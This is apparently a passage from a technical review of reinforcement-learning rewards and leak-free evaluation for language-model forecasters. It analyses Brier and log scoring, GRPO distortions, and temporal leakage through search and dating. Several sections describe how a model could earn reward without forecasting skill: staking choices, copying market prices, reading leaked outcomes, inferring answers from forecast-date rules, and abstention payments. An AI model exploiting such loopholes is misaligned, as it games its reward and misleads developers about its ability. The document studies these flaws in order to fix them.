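| $10 on every contract that looks underpriced | 58 | 0.329 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Same trades, stakes in proportion to the gap between forecast and price | 58 | 0.329 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 only where the gap exceeds 5 percentage points | 48 | 0.302 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| $10 on trades that pass Raven's filters | 42 | 0.258 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
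| Raven's filters and Raven's stakes | 42 | 0.258 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

The forecasts were poor. Answering 0.5 every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25, better than any row of the table, including the profitable one. Raven's filters reject trades when the market data is old, the model's confidence is low, few contracts are on offer or too much money already depends on one event. The Brier score improves down the table because the filters drop some of the worst forecasts without changing the others.

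The last two rules make the same 42 trades, so their difference of more than 20 percentage points comes entirely from the stakes. Raven bets a quarter of the Kelly amount,

stake = ¼ × (p − q) ÷ (1 − q) × bankroll,

subject to caps, where p is the forecast and q the price of the contract it buys. With a gap of five points, this formula puts nine times as much money on a $0.90 contract as on a $0.10 one. The proportional rule in the second row puts the same number of dollars on both, and so buys nine times as many of the cheap contracts. It therefore isn't the matching bet for the Brier score, which would buy equal numbers.

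Wang and colleagues argue that proportional stakes did so badly because the most money went on confident mistakes, which the filters would have removed. But they did not try proportional stakes on the 42 filtered trades, so the difference between the two formulas may matter just as much.

The profit itself is uncertain because the sample is small and some markets were still open at the end, so the calculation values those positions at the market price. A larger replay, which added 90 trades from an earlier version of the system and staked $10 on each, returned 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%. But the spread between the rules is large enough to make profit a problematic reward, since the same forecasts returned anywhere from −55.5% to +15.9%. If a model chooses its own stakes during training, it can raise its reward by betting better without forecasting better. If the developer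 fixes the stakes with a formula, that formula determines which forecasting errors lose the most money.

### What human traders' profits show

Joshua Della Vedova's paper *Who Profits from Prediction Markets? Execution, not Information* (February 2026), mentioned earlier, separates picking the right side from getting a favourable price. LeCompte's *Prediction Versus Execution* explains that it measures how favourable the price was by comparing the entry price with the contract's final value. Della Vedova sorts accounts into five types by activity. One type is bots, 73,935 accounts with more than 50 trades a day or more than 1,000 in total.

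More accurate traders did not make more money. According to Quantpedia, they were usually right because they bought after the news had moved the price. If prices are fair, a trader who waits until a contract costs $0.95 will be right about 95% of the time and only break even. A trader who pays $0.30 for contracts with a 40% chance of paying out will be wrong 60% of the time but make $0.10 per contract on average. The paper attributes profits mainly to patient orders, early entry and supplying offers for others to take. Quantpedia adds that the paper's bots behaved more like market makers than like people betting on outcomes.

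Akey, Grégoire and colleagues find a similar pattern in 588 million Polymarket trades. Successful traders posted limit orders, which wait in the order book at a chosen price, while unsuccessful traders accepted the prices on offer. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Traders who had a good month were somewhat more likely to have another the next month, though the researchers warn that this may reflect which traders stayed in the sample rather than skill.

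These results don't show that accurate probabilities are worthless. They again measure accuracy by hit rate, which rises automatically when someone buys expensive contracts. A Brier score can't be calculated from the account because it records only the purchase, and a trader who pays $0.30 might believe the chance is 35% or 90%. The bot category is based only on the number of trades, so it doesn't identify language models.

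The entry price matters for models too. Prophet Arena and PolyBench simulate only purchases at prices already on offer, and Prediction Arena didn't let its models place limit orders. The models in all three tests therefore couldn't use the strategy that earned successful human traders their money. If a developer added limit orders and rewarded profit, a model could earn money this way without improving its forecasts.

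## Scoring the stated probability at the time it is given

A developer who doesn't want to pay for trading skill can leave trades out of the reward. The model states a probability, and a program later compares that number with the outcome. The design has five steps:

1. The developer chooses a question with written resolution rules and a moment when the answer is still open.
2. The model gets the question and information from before that moment, either in its prompt or through search tools that return nothing later.
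3. The model states a probability. The program records it and accepts no revisions.
4. The program waits for the event or, for a past question, looks up the outcome.
5. The program pays a proper score, such as 1 − (p − y)², where p is the recorded probability and y the outcome.

This is the negative Brier score with 1 added, so a perfect forecast earns 1 and a confidently wrong one earns 0.

The developer has to choose when the model makes its forecast, because a model that could choose for itself would get a higher reward by waiting until the answer was almost clear. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2,113 past Polymarket questions and set each forecast between 7 and 90 days before the question resolved.

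### What locking the forecast removes

The reward depends only on p and y, so trading after the forecast cannot change it. Suppose the model says 0.55 for the $0.40 contract, the price rises to $0.60 the next day, and the event then fails to happen. A trader who bought on that forecast and sold the next day made 20 cents, while the locked forecast earns a reward of 1 − 0.55², or about 0.70. Exit timing could affect much of the result in Prediction Arena, where the models closed many positions early.

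Bet sizing no longer affects the score because every forecast carries the same weight. A model can still lose more with a forecast of 0.99 than with one of 0.60, but it can't give selected questions more weight. Arbitrage and subsidies no longer affect the score either, because the model holds no contracts and so can't lock in a gap between prices or collect interest on a long-dated position.

### Training runs that use this reward

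Turtel and colleagues were among the first to train a language model this way. Mantic, a forecasting company, described a larger run in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines. *FutureWorld* trains on events that haven't happened yet. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlphaBet, a system that forecasts the same event on several dates.

| Training run | Model | Training questions | Evidence | Change in score |
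|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model | 10,000 from Polymarket, then 100,000 more written by a language model | Headlines in the prompt | Brier 0.215 to 0.190 |
| Mantic, for Thinking Machines | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 written by a language model | Research report in the prompt | Metaculus baseline score 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better) |
| *FutureWorld* | Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters | 500 a day for eight days | The model's own searches | Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally better |
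| AlphaBet, by Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 Polymarket events on 3,965 event dates | The model's own searches in a dated archive | Summed Brier 0.731 to 0.626 |

The scores in the last column aren't comparable with each other. AlphaBet's questions can have many outcomes, so its summed Brier score can reach 2. Giving every outcome the same probability would score 0.771 on its test.

Turtel and colleagues' best model scored 0.199 when trained on the 10,000 Polymarket questions alone. The score improved to 0.190 after they added the 100,000 generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202, and Polymarket's prices scored 0.151. Training closed about two-fifths of the original gap to the market, and the calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062. All the test forecasts were dated after the last training question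 had resolved, so the model couldn't have learned test outcomes during training. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) later trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the same principle. They pointed out that the questions don't need human annotators because the outcomes become known with time.

Mantic's measure needs some translation. The forecasting platform Metaculus rescales the log score so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100:

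baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to the actual outcome).

Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. A score of 38.6 corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability of about 65% (a geometric average), and 45.8 to about 69%. A version trained without the research reports and Mantic's forecasting tools gained three points instead of seven.

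This test has a weakness. According to Thinking Machines, the training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, while the test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. A model that has learned how events turned out in late 2025 may have an advantage on questions about that spring, even if it has never seen them.

In FutureWorld, a program issues 500 questions at 20:00 each day about events due to resolve the next day. The model must search the web at least once before it answers. The program stores the model's searches and probability, looks up the outcomes at 20:30 the next evening, and then updates the model. Because the model answers before the event, nobody has to reconstruct what people knew at a past date.

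The live cycle trains the model only on next-day events, and it discards many questions because the program can't find their outcomes. *FutureWorld* reports that this happened to an average of 35.65% of questions over five days. Some of these questions were about events that had been postponed or cancelled. If most of those would have counted as NO, discarding them leaves too many YES outcomes, and the model learns to give probabilities that are too high.

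AlphaBet gets more training from each event by having the model forecast it on about four dates on average. For each forecast, the model searches only articles available by the forecast date and receives a separate Brier reward. Ye and colleagues compared this with a version that forecast the same 1,028 events on one date each, with the same number of rollouts and updates per step. The single-date version scored 0.668 and the full version 0.626. The difference was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the end and 0.017 for those made within three days of it.

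The extra dates give the model practice with different amounts of evidence about one event, but they don't provide extra outcomes. If an unlikely event happens, all four forecasts of it lose reward because of the same bad luck.

Ye and colleagues also tested how much of the gain came from finding better evidence and how much from turning evidence into a better probability. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and gave both sets to several models that couldn't search. All of these models forecast better from the trained model's articles, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. The reward improved the searches, but most of the gain came from how the model used the articles.

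### Details that change the best answer

All these developers chose the Brier score for their main runs. Mantic found training more stable with it than with the log score, perhaps because the Brier score is bounded, and bounded rewards vary less, as Thinking Machines explains. The log score also needs a floor to keep it finite, and the floor makes it improper.

Ye and colleagues prove this for the floor they used in a side experiment, which scored any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 if that outcome occurred. Suppose an event has a 0.2% chance. An honest forecast of 0.002 has an expected log score of −0.0144, while a forecast of 0 has a better one, −0.0138. The floor limits the penalty for a forecast of 0 if the event happens, but the forecast still gets the best possible score if it doesn't.

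By the same calculation, a forecaster does better by saying 0 even for events somewhat more likely than the floor, up to about 2.7 times the floor, which here is 0.27%. With a floor of −5 in natural logarithms, like the one Levy set, the limit is about 1.8%, so a candidate with a 1% chance of winning would get a forecast of 0. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, and rounding the forecast itself, so that 0 counts as 0.001 and 1 as 0.999, would remove it from the log score because nobody would then get credit for complete certainty.

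The earlier two-rollout example showed how GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo a proper score. Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to any number of outcomes. When groups are large, training aims at a distorted probability for each outcome k,

target for k ∝ true probability of k ÷ σ_k,

where σ_k is the standard deviation of the rewards across rollouts when k occurs (leaving out a small constant).

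Suppose an event has a 40% chance and the rollouts are split evenly between forecasts of 0.20 and 0.40. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.04 and 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Each outcome's weight is its probability divided by its standard deviation, or 0.4 ÷ 0.14 for YES and 0.6 ÷ 0.06 for NO, which gives a target of 0.22 instead of 0.40.

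A model can drift away from the true probability even if its forecasts start out accurate. When the rollouts on a yes/no question differ only slightly, the formula sets the target odds by multiplying the true odds by the model's current odds. If the true probability is 0.40 and the forecasts are close to it, the target odds are 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, a probability of 0.31. As the forecasts fall towards 0.31, the target falls too, so the model keeps drifting towards 0. This is consistent with the many forecasts of exactly 0 and 1 in Turtel and colleagues' standard GRPO run. With three or more outcomes, the division can also make the forecast probabilities too even.

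Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet with and without the division, under both the Brier and the log score. The division made both scores progressively worse. The model still picked the most likely outcome about as often as before, so a developer who checked only the share of correct answers would have missed the decline.

### Paying a model that gives no answer

When a model runs out of turns or writes something the program can't read as a probability, the developer has to decide how to score it. Turtel and colleagues and *FutureWorld* use a penalty equivalent to 0, the lowest possible score, on the scale of 1 − (p − y)². Thinking Machines' published training recipe, *Forecasting with RL*, does the same. AlphaBet also gives a missing answer the lowest possible score and subtracts further penalties for bad formatting. Ye and colleagues prove that these penalties don't change the best forecast,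 provided that the best forecaster can meet all the formatting rules.

Afifi and colleagues pay 0.55 for no answer. That looks generous, but a model that always answers 0.5 earns

1 − (0.5 − y)² = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75,

whether or not the event happens. An honest forecaster who knows the true chance q earns 1 − q(1 − q) on average, which is never below 0.75. Staying silent therefore costs at least 0.20.

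The margin matters because a payment above 0.75 would reverse the incentive. At 0.80, a forecaster would earn more on average by staying silent about any event with a chance between 28% and 72%, and forecasts of such events are often the most useful. Even at 0.55, silence sometimes earns more. A forecast of 0.70 for an event that doesn't happen earns 0.51, so in that group the training algorithm favours a rollout that never answered. Over many questions the incentive to answer prevails, and the share of questions that Afifi and colleagues' model answered rose from 79% to almost 100%.

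Missing answers also affect how test results look. Following Turtel and colleagues, Afifi and colleagues give each one a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5. They report that their trained model scored 0.254 on 265 test questions and beat four frontier models, the closest being Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. A model that refused every question would have scored 0.25, which is better than all five.

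The questions were hard because the researchers excluded those priced below $0.10 or above $0.90 and hid the prices from the models. The market scored 0.189. Training improved the model, reducing its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. The claim that it beat the frontier models is based on a lead of 0.002 over the best of them, and all of these models would have scored better by answering 0.5 every time.

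### The objection from noisy outcomes

A single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. Levy gives the example of predicting whether a die will show a six. If it does, the correct forecast of 1/6 gets a Brier score of 0.69, while a forecast of 1.0 gets a perfect score of 0. Over many rolls the correct forecast scores much better, averaging 0.14 against 0.83, but a training step may contain only one roll.

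The same problem affects the model's reasoning, because training reinforces the whole rollout. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a forecast can be correct by luck or wrong despite being well supported. Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a reward based on one outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome.

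Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, tested the objection on American football. The model had to give the probability that a team would win from a given point in a game. When the researchers rewarded each forecast against the final result, calibration got worse. They attribute this to the noisy reward, which pulled forecasts towards whichever result had occurred, and to training on the final number, which made the model's written reasoning incoherent.

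To remove the noise that luck adds to a game's result, they replace the result with an empirical win rate. Suppose that teams with the same lead and time remaining won 700 of 1,000 past games. The reward then depends on how far the forecast is from 0.70. If 0.70 is the true chance, the best forecast is still 0.70, because the average penalty for misreporting is the same as with single outcomes.

To protect the model's reasoning, Singh and colleagues either had the model answer directly, without reasoning, or let training adjust only the final probability. When answering directly, their 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model without special training. However, the frontier model and a simple statistical table reached the same Brier score. The language model had learned to match the table, and the market remained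 slightly ahead, which the researchers attribute to live information from the game.

But if the leading team's quarterback has just been injured and its true chance is 0.55, the win rate still rewards a forecast of 0.70. This limit is similar to the one Levy created by training on market prices. Win rates also require many comparable cases. Football has them, but leadership contests and peace negotiations usually don't.

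Single outcomes may still be useful for training despite the football result. Calibration improved in Turtel and colleagues' runs and in Afifi and colleagues', both of which scored each forecast against one outcome. Football may be especially difficult because every play in a game shares the same final result, so thousands of plays contain far fewer independent outcomes.

The concern about reasoning has more support. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation, some answers switched between English and Chinese or broke off into fragments. They added penalties for nonsense and a possible small bonus for a good explanation, so their final reward was not purely a Brier score. These changes helped, though some broken sentences remained.

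Another response is to grade the model's research against a rubric, a list of criteria for good forecasting work. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* notes that this feedback arrives before the outcome. But a rubric isn't a proper scoring rule for the probability, and a model can satisfy the criteria without becoming more accurate.

### What a forecaster can still earn without skill

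Easy questions raise the average score. If an event has a 98% chance, a forecaster who says 0.98 earns 0.98 on average. This matters less during training, because the rollouts in a group all answer the same question, and subtracting the group's average score removes most of the effect of the question's difficulty. It is a problem when comparing average scores from different sets of questions.

Knowing how often events of a certain kind happen also earns reward. Thinking Machines' recipe trains on Prophet Arena questions and includes two useful reference points. On its validation questions, the Brier rewards were:

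| Forecaster | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 for every question | 0.7500 |
| The share of YES outcomes in the training data, for every question | 0.7709 |
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | 0.7998 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 0.8294 |
| GLM-5.3 before training | 0.7952 |
| GLM-5.3 after training | 0.8475 |

A forecaster could therefore earn 0.77 of an average reward of 0.83 without knowing anything about the individual questions. In Mantic's test, too, someone who answered every question with 18.8%, the share of YES outcomes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, nearly half of the trained model's 45.8.

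A model that ignored base rates would forecast badly. But a habit of predicting NO, learned on an exchange where most questions resolve that way, stops helping when the mix of questions changes. Some of AlphaBet's improvement may come from such a habit. When Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the questions without any articles, the trained model still scored 0.035 better, more than half of its advantage when both read the same articles. To correct for this, a developer can subtract the score of a constant base-rate forecast, but a model that learns separate base rates for sport, weather and politics would still keep some of the benefit.

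The reward is also the same whether the model worked out its forecast or copied it. *FutureWorld* doesn't block prediction-market sites during searches, so a model that finds a price of $0.40 and repeats it gets the same reward as one that reaches 0.40 from the evidence. A model that finds the leaked result in a misdated article and answers 1.00 gets the maximum reward, and training then reinforces that search.

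## Keeping later information out of the forecast

Most of the training runs above use questions that have already resolved, so the answers are on the web and the model may already have learned them. To reward only forecasting, the developer has to set an information cutoff for each question and keep later information from reaching the forecaster.

Even a partial leak can be worth a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leak as a pull towards the outcome:

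forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome,

where w runs from 0 (no leak) to 1 (the model knows the answer). The pull multiplies the forecast's error by 1 − w, and so multiplies the Brier score by (1 − w)². Suppose the event behind the $0.40 contract happens. An honest forecast of 0.40 scores 0.36. With w = 0.5, the forecast becomes 0.70 and scores 0.09, so half a leak brings three-quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast becomes 0.20 and scores 0.04 instead of 0.16. At a true chance of 40%, the leaky forecast averages 0.06 and the market price 0.24. That is a score gap of 0.18 with no forecasting skill at all.

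Leaked information improves a forecaster's score most when the outcome is surprising. If an event with a 2% chance happens, a leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome improves the Brier score from 0.96 to 0.24. If an event with a 98% chance happens, the score is already almost perfect. Leaks do more harm in training than in testing, because the model learns to rely on leaked information, which is useless for questions that are still open.

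### What the model already knows

A language model's training data ends at a date called its training cutoff. If a question resolved before then, the training data may include the result, and restricting the model's searches won't help. Developers usually publish the cutoff, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the published date is only a guideline. A version of GPT-4o with a documented cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers changed the prompt to state a cutoff of November 2023, the model gave the date and place of their meeting on 15 November. The researchers add that the press had discussed the visit in October, so the answer may have been a guess.

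The release date is a safer limit, because a released model's weights normally don't change. Afifi and colleagues used only questions whose forecast and resolution dates both came after their base model's release.

The usual test for this kind of leak compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison can't separate leakage from recency. A model legitimately knows more about the months around its cutoff, and its scores can fall as that knowledge becomes outdated, even without a leak. They scored five flagship models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of these questions, by as much as 0.061 on a Brier scale.

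Similar scores on older and newer questions don't rule out memory either. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave four Claude models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without any search. Each model's scores on questions resolved by the end of 2024 and on those resolved from 30 June 2025 differed by about 0.03 at most, and the older questions got the worse scores. But the two groups may not be equally hard. The researchers also list training cutoffs after 30 June 2025 for three of the four models, one of them in January 2026, so those models may have seen some of the outcomes in the newer group. Heavily traded questions were harder than obscure ones only in the newer group, which suggests that the models remembered widely reported results from the older group.

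To measure the leak, Zhang and Stadie use a second model whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. In an invented example, the audited model scores 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.21 on later ones, while the second model scores 0.20 and 0.22 on the same groups. The second model can't have learned the answers in training, so its change of 0.02 must come from the timing and difficulty of the questions. Subtracting that from the audited model's change of 0.06 gives an estimated leak of 0.04. This works only if timing would affect both models' forecasts equally without a leak, and using a second model that is too weak exaggerates the estimate. On frontier models, their methods detected one leak located at a training cutoff. They found no significant leakage at the tested boundaries in five models that would have looked suspicious under the simple comparison.

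Forecasting training can itself create the same problem. In Mantic's run, for example, some training questions had later dates than the test questions. Turtel and colleagues prevented this by training in date order, but Paleka and colleagues object that this method teaches the model to predict only a short way ahead of what it has just learned.

### Search results and misdated pages

Google and DuckDuckGo let users limit a search to pages from before a given date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters on resolved Metaculus questions. They set the limit at each question's opening date, fetched roughly 100 pages per question and had a language model grade how much each page revealed about the outcome.

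| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 393 | 389 |
| Pages containing later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly pointed to the outcome | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

A model that reads five pages will encounter fewer leaks than this. The grader's labels also matched human labels exactly in only 76.1% of 134 checked cases, though most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. Leaks were more common when the date limit was earlier, because older pages have had more time to change. About 46% of pages contained later information when the limit was in 2021 or 2022, compared with about 27% when it was in 2025.

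The researchers then gave the pages to gpt-oss-120b and asked it to forecast 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that had strong leaks. Nearly all the apparent benefit of search in this test therefore came from leaks. Each of these questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

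Later information gets past a date filter in several ways:

- Sites edit pages after publication. For a question about North Korean missile launches before 2024, with a limit in November 2021, Google returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches through 2023.
- Old articles carry new surroundings. A 2016 article came back with a "related articles" box that mentioned a launch in December 2023.
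- Stated dates can be wrong. One page claimed a last update in 2020 but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- Silence can be informative. A timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 that mentions no war answers the question of whether there would be a war by 2024.

The filter cannot check pages that have no date. The developer can discard them all and lose some valid background, or keep them and risk including pages that reveal the result.

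Search ranking is harder to fix, since it can leak later information even when the pages are old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, a year before the pandemic, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Today's search engine appears to rank old pages by what later became important. A simple keyword search would avoid this, but it would find less.

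### Forecast dates counted back from the answer

The forecast date can reveal the outcome even when no page the model reads contains later information. Suppose a developer trains a model on questions of the form "Will X happen by 30 June?" Each market closes as soon as X happens, or on 30 June if it doesn't. The developer wants forecasts made 30 days ahead, so she counts back 30 days from the day each market closed. Every question that ended in NO then has a forecast date of 31 May. If X happened on 10 May, the forecast date is 10 April. The model sees both the deadline and the forecast date, and with enough training it can learn that any date other than 31 May means YES.

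Choosing the interval at random only partly hides the pattern. Afifi and colleagues draw the forecast date from the period 7 to 90 days before resolution. If a question asks whether X will happen by 30 June and stays open until then, the forecast date falls between 1 April and 23 June. A forecast date in March is possible only if the question closed early, which means X happened.

For the next table, suppose X has a 40% chance of happening and, if it happens, is equally likely to do so on any day from 1 January to 30 June. The middle column shows the correct probability for someone who knows only that X hasn't happened yet. The last column shows the correct probability for someone who also knows how the developer chose the date.

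| Forecast date | Honest probability | Probability given the date rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 31% | 100% |
| 31 March | 25% | 100% |
| 1 April | 25% | 24% |
| 1 June | 10% | 8% |

About three-quarters of the questions that end in YES would get a date before 1 April, so a model that learned the rule would answer them with certainty. The effect on Afifi and colleagues' results depends on how many of their questions closed before their deadlines.

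The developer can fix this by choosing the date using only what people knew when the question opened. One way is to pick a random day between the opening and the stated deadline, and skip the question if it had already closed by that day. The model can still infer that X hasn't happened yet, but a real forecaster on that day would know this too.

A test set can give away answers in a similar way if it includes only questions that have resolved. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If that question appears in a test run in 2025, the answer has to be NO, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could yet have confirmed a YES. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early like this, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for anyone who knew they had resolved by August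 2024. They propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

### Filtering a live search

Afifi and colleagues' model searches the live web, and three layers filter the results. The first blocks a list of domains, including prediction markets and their known mirrors, which also stops the model from copying a market price. The second discards pages published after the information cutoff and deletes individual lines that contain later facts. In the third, Claude Haiku compares each remaining result with the question and its cutoff, then keeps or drops it. This layer handles undated pages and indirect hints. For Wikipedia, the model gets the article as it stood before the cutoff. This keeps out later edits, but only for that site.

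The researchers used labelled examples to compare how well five models could detect evidence that leaked later information. Haiku made no mistakes. The other four more often rejected valid evidence than let leaks through, which keeps leaks from distorting the reward but gives the forecaster less evidence to use.

One of their recorded rollouts shows how little information the judge can leave the model. On 11 June 2026, the model had to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June. The judge rejected a Wikipedia article on the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal. The model's next search returned only an August 2024 article about the coming presidential election, and the judge rejected the full page when the model tried to open it. Those pages may well have contained leaks, but without them the model was left reasoning about Trump's campaign positions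 from nearly two years earlier.

Such a filter also affects what the model learns. Training reduced the number of searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout, partly because the model learned not to search again after empty or filtered results. That is reasonable in this environment, but the same model might give up too early on a live question with no filter. The model could also learn to treat a rejected page as a sign that the event happened, since sites are more likely to rewrite a page about an event that did. Paleka and colleagues point out that dropping an updated article also removes its original text, which may have pointed to the wrong outcome, and a forecaster that never sees this misleading evidence looks better than it should.

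In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured how often leaks get through a similar system, which combines a date-restricted search with a model that checks each result for later information. Unlike Afifi and colleagues' judge, this model isn't shown the question, so it can't pass on hints about the answer, but it also can't detect when a harmless-looking fact settles the question. An audit with human checks found leaks in 1.37% of the results that remained after filtering.

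That is far lower than the 33% of pages in El Lahib and colleagues' test, although the two studies count leaks differently. But Ma and colleagues allow four searches per rollout, with five results each. If all 20 results remained and leaks were independent, 24% of rollouts would contain at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower that share, and many wouldn't reveal the answer.

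Some errors in detecting leaks are hard to avoid because an article can mention a later date without revealing later information. A May article may mention a central-bank meeting on 17 June because it was already scheduled, while an updated version may report the decision. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes this as the basic difficulty in classifying leaks. Its audit of 2,272 search results used a different model from the one that had filtered them, to make it less likely that both would make the same mistakes.

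### A frozen archive of dated news

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the live web with a fixed archive of 18.8 million English-language news articles from March 2025 to May 2026. The text comes from Common Crawl, which regularly saves copies of web pages, so it doesn't include later edits to those pages. The search program removes articles dated after the forecast date before it ranks the rest, and checks the date again when the model opens an article.

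The archive's reliability depends on its dates. It uses the stated publication date for 58.6% of articles, the last modification date for 28.3%, and the day Common Crawl saved the page for 13.1%. A 'saved' date can be too late, which delays when an article becomes available but doesn't leak later information. A publication date is riskier, because the site may have edited the article between that date and the day Common Crawl saved it. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 read the 15 most relevant articles available two days before each event closed, without telling it the outcome. They removed events if it found a leak or too little evidence for an informed forecast. This cut the training events from 1,777 to 1,338 and the evaluation events from 378 to 230.

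They also separate training from evaluation by time. Training events must open and close between June 2025 and the end of February 2026, and evaluation events between March and May 2026. They exclude events that cross 1 March. This split keeps evaluation outcomes out of training, but it also limits the evaluation to questions that last less than three months.

All 12 models they tested had a training cutoff or release date before March 2026. Without search tools, the models' average summed Brier score stayed at about 0.77 throughout the events' lives, the same as they would get by giving every outcome equal probability. This is some evidence that the models didn't remember the answers. With the archive, every model improved, and the average score fell from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last. So clean evidence can help, despite what El Lahib and colleagues found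 with their clean pages.

*Forecast-Dojo* reduces the problem with forecast dates but doesn't remove it. Each event has three to ten dates spread over its life until two days before it closed, so both YES and NO events have early dates. But short events get more dates per day. Under the paper's formula, a "by 30 June" question that opens on 1 January and runs to the deadline gets 10 dates in 179 days, while one that closes on 1 March gets 8 in 58. A given day in January is about two and a half times as likely to be a forecast date for the question that closed early, so a forecast date in January is weak evidence for YES.

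A news archive also lacks information that traders had, such as private polling, specialist data and foreign-language reporting. All 12 models fell short of the market, but they may have lacked information rather than skill.

### Hindcast and the day before close

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays 216 Polymarket questions against a frozen archive of Reddit. The archive contains about 221,000 posts and 18.1 million comments from 20 forums, dated January 2024 to January 2026. Each post and comment has an exact creation time, and every tool the model can use checks that this time is before the cutoff. The archive preserves posts as they were captured, so later edits don't enter it.

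Later information may still enter the archive through votes. The archive includes only posts with a voting score of at least 5, and people can vote after the cutoff. If correct predictions gain votes once the event has happened, the archive will contain more correct predictions than a reader could have picked out at the time.

The information cutoff is the day before a market closes. By then, the evidence for many outcomes is nearly complete, so a good score mainly reflects the model's ability to find and interpret that evidence rather than foresight. The event may sometimes already be over, because Polymarket takes days to settle a disputed outcome, and the "day before" can fall after the result if a market's recorded close comes after settlement. Ye and colleagues remark that on questions about sport, awards and commodity prices, an agent that finds the right thread can "read the answer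 back".

The rule also reveals as much as any rule could about the answer to a "by 30 June" question. If the question resolves NO, its forecast date is 29 June, and any earlier date means it resolved YES.

Most of Hindcast's forecasts are made before the market's last day, because the archive ends on 31 January 2026 and any market that closed later gets that date as its cutoff. The median gap between cutoff and close is therefore 23 days. A useful side effect is that forecasters can't tell from the shared cutoff date when each of these markets closed.

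The researchers also tested two models with cutoffs a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each market's life. The results hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, got 61.0% of outcomes right with the cutoff at the first quarter and 63.4% with it at the end. The researchers conclude that the late cutoff doesn't explain the benefit of searching the archive. That seems fair for these two models, but the small difference also suggests that the models made little use of the news that arrived between the cutoffs.

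Searching Reddit improved the Brier score for eight of nine models. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement, from 0.234 to 0.179. But an archive free of leaks can still be a poor source for some questions. Searching made forecasts worse on questions about which song would top the Billboard chart, where the models mistook fans' enthusiasm for evidence.

### Questions whose answers don't exist yet

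The remaining defence is to ask about events that haven't happened. *FutureWorld*, the live training environment described earlier, does this with questions from 72 websites. The training data, web pages and forecast date can't reveal the answer, because it doesn't exist yet. The model can therefore search the whole web, and the developer doesn't need a leak filter that might discard valid evidence.

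A model can still have too much information on a live question if the outcome is effectively decided before it answers. For example, a website may publish an official figure tomorrow that another source reported this morning. The developer therefore has to check when the information became public as well as when the question resolves.

The main drawback is delay. Afifi and colleagues updated their model 33 times during training. If each update had to wait for a new set of 30-day questions to resolve, the run would take 990 days, or about two years and eight months. Overlapping the sets would shorten this, but then the reward for a forecast would arrive after the model had changed. *FutureWorld* keeps the wait to a day by asking only about the next day's events, so the model gets no practice at forecasting months ahead.

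A developer can't repeat a live test under the same conditions. A model released next year will have access to the outcomes of this week's events, and the web it searches will have changed. Frozen archives let the developer compare old and new models under the same conditions, provided that the new model's training data ends before the archived events resolved.

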